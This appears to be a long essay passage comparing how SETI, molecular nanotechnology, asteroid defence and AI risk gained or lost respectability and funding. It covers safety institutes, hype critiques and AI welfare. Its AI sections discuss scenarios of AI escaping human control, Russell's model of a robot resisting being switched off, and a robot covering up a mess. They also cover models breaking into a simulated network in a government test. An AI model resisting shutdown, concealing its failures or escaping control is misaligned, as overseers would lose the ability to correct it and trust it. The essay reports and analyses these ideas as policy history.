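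The word "technosignatures" helped SETI regain government support. In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter recalls that Alan Stern, near the end of his time as head of NASA's science programmes, reworded a call for proposals to cover technosignatures as well as "biosignatures", the signs of any kind of life. Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman, helped remove the National Science Foundation's ban. The new word made SETI look like a branch of astrobiology, which was already respectable. It is also more accurate, because astronomers can look for traces of technology other than radio messages. NASA now describes itself as "very much interested" in technosignatures. Astronomers can again apply for grants, though that is much less than the ten-year programme they lost.

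### Molecular nanotechnology

Officials kept the name "nanotechnology" but dropped the idea that had made it famous. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word to describe building things molecule by molecule. His "assemblers" would be molecular machines that held reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond, one after another, building a product with every atom where the designer wanted it.

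A single assembler would work too slowly to be useful. At a billion atoms a second, it would take about 19 million years to build 12 grams of carbon, which contain roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms. Factories would need enormous numbers of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

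In 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. That April Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* about the dangers of technology that could copy itself. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* described a swarm of tiny robots that escapes from a laboratory. Companies selling stain-resistant fabrics and new materials did not want customers or investors to think of killer robots. Salon (2003) reported that the business camp preferred to talk about specific products already within reach.

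Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific advocate, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. Drexler's organisation, the Foresight Institute, says Smalley did so because he feared Joy's warnings would threaten government funding. This is an opponent's account, and Smalley also had technical objections.

Smalley argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and they would stick to the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied in an open letter, reprinted in the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, that his assemblers had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, position molecules without fingers.

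Smalley then changed his argument. In *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, he accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would guide reactions mechanically, and that his factories would contain no roaming robots. Smalley was not convinced, and ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

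Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also asked a good question about chemistry, though. Drexler had published detailed calculations, but nobody had built an assembler.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The House's version had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. The final Act called instead for a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to position them. Chemists could already do this in simple cases. The Act also created a centre on the ethics of nanotechnology. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post, complained that the government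 wanted people to debate a science it had already decided was impossible and unworthy of study.

Drexler's supporters saw this as exclusion. A commentary in The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were paying for molecular manufacturing, and that nobody had made a scientific case against it that held up. A reply to another New Atlantis piece on nanotechnology disputed the familiar story that chemists had hijacked the programme, calling it a "futurists' fable". Chemists and materials scientists also had experiments ready to run, which was a legitimate reason to fund them.

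Drexler made it harder for officials to side with him. In an open letter to the president, he wrote that "policy makers need not defer to the judgment of narrow technical experts" and should make molecular machine systems a central priority. An official who followed that advice would have had to overrule the scientists she relied on for protection and back a project that had no working example and was associated with a well-known horror story.

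A National Academies committee reviewed Drexler's kind of manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become. It did not declare them impossible, as Smalley had, and it recommended that the government fund researchers who could link the theory to experiments. That was a sensible standard, but it left Drexler's supporters in much the same position as cold fusion researchers, who needed results to get funding but could not produce them without it. The Department of Energy later funded some small projects on part of the idea under the name "atomically precise manufacturing".

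### Asteroid impacts

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported that a thin layer of rock at Gubbio, in Italy, contained unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The layer dated from 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out. The team proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. Most scientists outside palaeontology came to agree over the following decade, and in 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico as the impact site.

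Scientists accepted that impacts had happened in the past before they were willing to discuss future ones. In 1988 the planetary scientist Clark Chapman and David Morrison submitted a paper about the present danger of impacts for a conference on the extinction of the dinosaurs. The organisers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the extinction. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. *Science* later declined to send an article by the two men out for review, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

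Some delays had causes other than embarrassment. NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid and comet impacts in 1981 but never published the report. Chapman interviewed participants and concluded that this was mainly because the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much and never finished writing it. Some people had suspected that the report was held back because it discussed nuclear weapons in space.

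In 1990 a House committee under George Brown, a Democrat from California, told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop them. Morrison chaired the first study. It proposed a 25-year search with six telescopes, at a cost of $50 million plus $10 million a year, to find 90 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit.

The second study did the subject great damage. Its participants met in private at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1992. A prominent participant, Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the "Star Wars" missile defence plan, wanted to practise by bombing a real asteroid. Others discussed antimatter. Many had prepared ways to shoot down very small asteroids, which burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Chapman asked the organisers to take his name off the report. A headline in the *Wall Street Journal* read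 "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

At the time, NASA wanted as little as possible to do with asteroid impacts. It printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. It had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for searches, but that shrank to less than $500,000. Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science, thought the subject competed with basic research. In *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002), Morrison told Congress that ten years earlier the subject had very little support outside Brown's committee.

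People had good reason to distrust Teller's plans. The Cold War had just ended, and weapons laboratories needed a new threat to justify their work. Sagan pointed out that a technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. But these concerns were about bombs in space and did not justify refusing money for telescopes.

In July 1994 the pieces of a broken comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, crashed into Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see with small telescopes. The crashes made the danger of an impact on Earth believable, and before the last piece had landed, Congress asked NASA for a new plan to search for threatening objects. A committee led by Eugene Shoemaker proposed one that would cost about $60 million over ten years. NASA sent it to Congress in August 1995 but recommended not starting because money was tight, and Congress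 held no hearing on it.

In another embarrassment, astronomers announced in March 1998 that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. Two films about impacts were about to open. At a hearing in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject. Its officials now had more to fear from ignoring asteroids than from studying them, and NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years.

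Morrison reports that NASA spent only about $3 million a year on the search, and that astronomers had found nearly 60 per cent of these asteroids about halfway through. By March 2013 they had found 95 per cent of the roughly 1,000 near-Earth objects large enough to destroy civilisation, according to Physics Today's *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress* (2013).

### Why the asteroid search survived

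Asteroid researchers could calculate the danger. A person's yearly risk is the number of impacts per year multiplied by the share of humanity that each would kill. If an impact that killed half the population happened once in a million years, everybody's yearly risk would be one in two million. Morrison puts the actual risk at about one in a million, perhaps two or three times lower, and notes that one in a million is roughly the risk of dying on a return flight. Officials could compare such a figure with those for earthquakes and air crashes, but Drake's equation gave them no figure they could defend at a hearing.

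Astronomers looking for asteroids could also measure their progress. There were only about a thousand large ones to find, and astronomers could work out where each would go for the next century or so. One pair of telescopes in New Mexico was discovering about one near-Earth asteroid of any size every day. Finding none on course for the Earth was good news and a reason to finish the search. Tarter, by contrast, had to ask Congress for more money after searches that had found nothing.

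| Topic | What was known about the odds | First step | Visible event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterrestrial intelligence | Almost every factor was a guess | Radio survey, about $12 million a year | None |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Nobody could predict how well it would work | No agreed experiment | None, apart from scenes in fiction |
| Asteroid impacts | Craters and telescopes gave a rate | Telescope survey, about $3 million a year | A comet hit Jupiter in 1994 |

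A low price and a powerful supporter in Congress were not enough, because the SETI survey was also cheap and George Brown also supported SETI, calling it "valid science". Asteroid researchers had other advantages, which complicate the comparison. They offered protection rather than an answer to a question asked out of curiosity, and the Air Force had suitable telescopes and an interest in using them. Three cases are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

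### Planetary defence today

After the first search went well, Congress set a harder target. A 2005 law named after Brown required NASA to find, by 2020, 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide, which are big enough to destroy a city. NASA had found only about 45 per cent of them by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

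NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the rest by detecting their heat. Budget problems raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028, though The Space Review reported that the telescope might be ready in the autumn of 2027. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

NASA has also tested a version of the asteroid defense that people once mocked Teller for proposing, but without the bomb. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger one. A European probe, Hera, was approaching the pair in November 2026 to examine the result, according to The Planetary Society's *Legacies and impacts* (2026).

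Officials no longer risk ridicule by supporting planetary defence. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12 per cent said the same of sending people to the Moon. Yet in May 2025 the office responsible for planetary defence had one full-time civil servant and one contractor. For 2027 the White House has proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. Officials who neglect the work are still very unlikely to be in office when a dangerous asteroid arrives.

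## How AI risk gained respectability and became a political label

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause large-scale harm, including through loss of human control. The people who first warned about it had no record of past events from which to estimate how often it happens, as the asteroid researchers had with craters. They also had to start from the premise that machines might one day match human intelligence, which many AI researchers were reluctant to discuss in public.

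### Whether talk of human-level AI was disreputable

Nilsson (2010), a Stanford computer scientist who once headed the AAAI, writes that a concern for "respectability" stifled some researchers. He heard colleagues say that people used to criticise AI for its "flossiness", and that after so much solid progress the field shouldn't risk its good name. He thinks one result was a move away from "strong AI", the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, towards "weak AI", which builds aids to human thought.

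Such fears were older than the AI winters. When Nilsson interviewed for a job at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961, a researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could damage his reputation.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up human-level AI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had themselves spent years defending an unfashionable idea, "thought I was pretty crazy", he said. Legg also came up with a less provocative name for the goal, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). New Savanna (2022) quotes the researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked friends for alternatives to "Real AI", the working title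 of a book he was editing around 2002, because he knew that title was too controversial.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, described his colleagues' reaction to the dangers as "denial". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he cites a report by prominent AI researchers that called superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no argument. He compares this to cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects that tribalism led researchers to defend their field against what they saw as an attack on AI.

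None of the three men blames the AI winters by name. Nilsson's colleagues, who remembered "flossiness", come closest, and Price met people who dismissed the danger because of AI's old hype. The winters probably added to the embarrassment, but this testimony doesn't show that they were the main cause.

There is also evidence that human-level AI was never off limits as a goal. Brooks (2018), a roboticist, thinks this goal attracted most researchers to the field in its first sixty years. Nilsson argued in AI Magazine, in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), that the field was about to return to programs with general, humanlike competence. He was an eminent professor by then and could do so safely. Researchers could apparently hold the ambition, and senior ones could write about it, but it was harder to name a date or call success dangerous. Even Nilsson's history has little on the danger. According to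 *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, a LessWrong post, it mentions an institute concerned with the risk without explaining the risk.

Some people avoided the topic because they thought it unimportant. According to the Alignment Forum, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from more immediate threats, and Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. The Next Web's *The AGI hype train is running out of steam* quotes the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who wrote as late as November 2021 that she had yet to see work on AGI she could take seriously.

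### Sponsors, grants and research problems

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out in detail how a machine far more capable than people might escape their control. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* followed in 2019. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) calls Bostrom's book "unabashedly" weird and says that Russell's somehow makes the risk "not sound weird" while keeping all the strange parts. Russell began with familiar problems such as social-media algorithms and mostly avoided the far future. He was also a famous computer scientist, which is why the reviewer could imagine his own mother agreeing with the book.

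In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who worried about the technology. The meeting produced an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter was mild enough for almost anyone to sign, so a signature is weak evidence that somebody had changed their mind. Thousands signed it, including Bengio, who still thought Legg's forecast was crazy.

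The money that followed is better evidence. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million. About 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 of them received around $7 million in total. The applicants were willing to be publicly associated with the subject once someone would fund the work. The professors in the UFO surveys had also said that grants would do the most to bring them into that subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*, Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with $5.6 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

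Researchers also needed problems they could work on without first settling whether machines would take over the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described five such problems. Its main example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it.

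Russell's group did the same with the fear that a machine would resist being switched off. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the owner switch it off if she objects. If the owner knows what she wants, she will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting for her is worth

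E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot gives a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the owner decide is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, but only while it is uncertain about what people want. The result depends on the owner judging correctly, and Slate Star Codex points out that the robot also needs a sensible starting range of guesses about human wishes, which Russell admitted no working system had. But a doctoral student could improve on this model and publish the work in an ordinary journal.

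Surveys suggest that support for AI safety research grew among machine-learning researchers in these years. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences whether society should prioritise AI safety research more. The share who said yes rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was 70 per cent in 2023. Most of those invited didn't answer, and AI improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so the figures can't show how much of the change the grants and research agendas caused.

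### The sentence of May 2023 and the institutes

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in early 2023 because of the new language models, after a decade of respectable sponsors had failed to persuade them. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, among them Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing together weakened the reputation trap, because each scientist risked less by endorsing a view that hundreds of other well-known scientists endorsed on the same day.

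It is harder to show that the sentence changed what governments did. Britain had already announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on advanced AI five weeks before the sentence appeared, and that taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. The same month, at a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 nations including the United States warned of "serious, even catastrophic harm", as *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025) reports. The signatures may have helped ministers to use such words.

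The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models. NIST quoted the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, as saying that safety was "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". Groups representing Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies lobbied Congress to make the institute permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. At that time, officials who supported the institute had industry support, which NASA's SETI managers never had.

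### FTX, "doomers" and the charge of hype

By then, a funder of work on AI risk had been disgraced. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison for fraud. He was the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in the movement regard AI risk as a leading priority. In its few months of existence, his foundation had promised about $160 million to causes that included AI risk. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

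The most prominent endorsement of concern about AI risk came only six months after FTX collapsed, even though stigma by association seemed likely. It was a statement from the Center for AI Safety, which had itself received about $6.5 million from FTX. Evidently the signatories either didn't think fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange was evidence about the risks of AI, or thought their reputations could withstand the connection.

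The effective altruism movement's name suffered more. Critics blamed the movement again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the board's members had links to effective altruism. People stopped using the label but kept working on AI risk. In 2025 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* she didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated, although several of the company's founders and early backers had been close to the movement.

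A second charge is that companies talk about the risk to promote themselves. A firm that says its product could end civilisation is also advertising the product's power, and it may find the rules it asks for easier to follow than smaller rivals would. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had once compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

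The charge that AI risk is marketing doesn't explain where the worry came from. Russell lists Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky among those who raised it, long before there was an AI industry to promote. Legg formed his forecast about a decade before he had a company, and Hinton left Google before signing the one-sentence statement. The charge is a better reason to discount what companies say now. Morris argues that listeners learn less from a warning the speaker would have given anyway. Listeners should therefore give more weight to people with nothing to sell, but many have treated the whole subject as marketing.

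The label "doomer" covers both people who think catastrophe is nearly certain and people who give it a 5 per cent chance, which is close to the median answer in several of the AI Impacts surveys. By October 2025 the word had also become a label for political opponents. In August David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and two months later he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators.

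### The renamed institutes

On 11 February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). His best-known line, quoted in the Spectator's *Read*, was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

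Three days later Britain renamed its institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. *Wired* reported in March that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement it asked partner organisations to sign. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June.

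| Body | New name | Work after the change |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025) | Testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; foreign AI systems |
| NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium (May 2026) | Six groups, including risks and impacts, bias, and chemical and biological security |

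The timing suggests that Britain was responding to Washington, though officials must have prepared the change before Vance spoke. At its launch in 2023, the British institute had promised to study social harms such as bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. It mainly gave up the work on social harms. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the turn towards defence. Loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Ten days after the renaming, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for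 research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

The language was harsher in Washington. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer face such limits. The same document directed CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its examples don't include loss of control, which would be the hardest risk for a tester to demonstrate in advance.

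The centre nevertheless continued to test models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

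Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the centre's position then weakened. In April the White House had removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre still has respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. But its British counterpart has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their 2026 models, and credited the American centre with none.

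In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the centre's latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name now includes superintelligence, the idea that made Bostrom's book sound weird in 2014, and no longer includes "safety".

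### Whether people now avoid the topic

AI risk is not taboo in the companies or in Britain. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some extra access. Still, the institute published an alarming result about a leading American company's products, even though its name was supposed to signal less interest in safety.

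AI companies have also given outsiders access. Anthropic gives six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, much the same access as employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI admits four organisations, which publish independently, though it can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These arrangements show that specialists in AI risk are in demand. They are weaker evidence that the companies are open in general, because the companies decide whom to admit and what to show them.

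The American government is the doubtful case, because its officials are willing to treat AI as dangerous but seem to avoid the word "safety" and to prefer not to discuss the evidence in public. In 2026 it acted on the dangers of particular models by putting export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and holding up a release by OpenAI. Transformer reports that tests by the government's own experts had little influence on those decisions. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August and still hadn't published it a month later.

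Burns was penalized, though reportedly because of his former employer and not his subject. Nobody appears to have done a survey like Kempner's, asking AI researchers with federal grants, or civil servants at NIST, which words or projects they have dropped since 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists consortium groups on bias and on "risks and impacts", which suggests that some of the old work continues under a blander description.

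### Attacking the people who spread hype

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is harmful whether or not it is accurate. They define hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. In their view, these stories concentrate money and power in a few companies, spread AI quickly across sectors, and deprive the public of its say over where the technology goes. Most critics of hype say that its claims are false and that the public should learn more about how AI works. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green argue that teaching people the facts won't prevent these harms, so opponents should undermine "hypers' legitimacy" and organise to pursue other paths.

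This argument has considerable merit. Herbert Simon's critics could wait for his forecasts to fail, but a critic who relied on AI failing in 2026 would have been disappointed. A company's prediction can also come true partly because people believed it and invested in it. Being right about what a machine can do does not entitle anyone to decide how a school or hospital uses it.

The remedy, attacking speakers' legitimacy because of what their claims accomplish, is riskier than the diagnosis. It ignores whether the claims are true, which is how topics become taboo. Such attacks would also be hard to confine to their intended targets. The executive who says that AI will transform everything and the scientist who warns that it might escape control both say that AI is extremely powerful. If saying so becomes a sign of bad faith, the scientist will probably suffer more, because the executive still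 has a product to sell. Critics could avoid much of this by challenging companies' authority to make decisions for everyone else while still judging their factual claims by the evidence.

### AI welfare

Asking whether AI systems can be harmed is now roughly as respectable as asking whether they are dangerous was ten years ago. The idea that they can be harmed had an unlucky start in 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, announced that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Google fired him, and many researchers ridiculed the claim. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argued more cautiously that there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would soon be conscious or otherwise matter morally, and that companies should prepare. Anthropic hired one of its authors.

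On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would forbid users from subjecting its models to "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. He also thinks protecting their welfare is "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that it matters will become very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026).

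If Suleyman is right about consciousness, Anthropic's rule protects nobody, but it does little direct harm because it rarely applies. His second objection matters more. Price's rule for investigating unlikely claims works best when an investigation can waste only time and money, and Suleyman says that taking this claim seriously could itself help cause a catastrophe. But his argument is about what developers teach their models, so it gives no reason to avoid studying whether models have experiences, and a study that found none would help his case. Developers could also test his prediction by training two otherwise similar models, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how readily each accepts being shut down.
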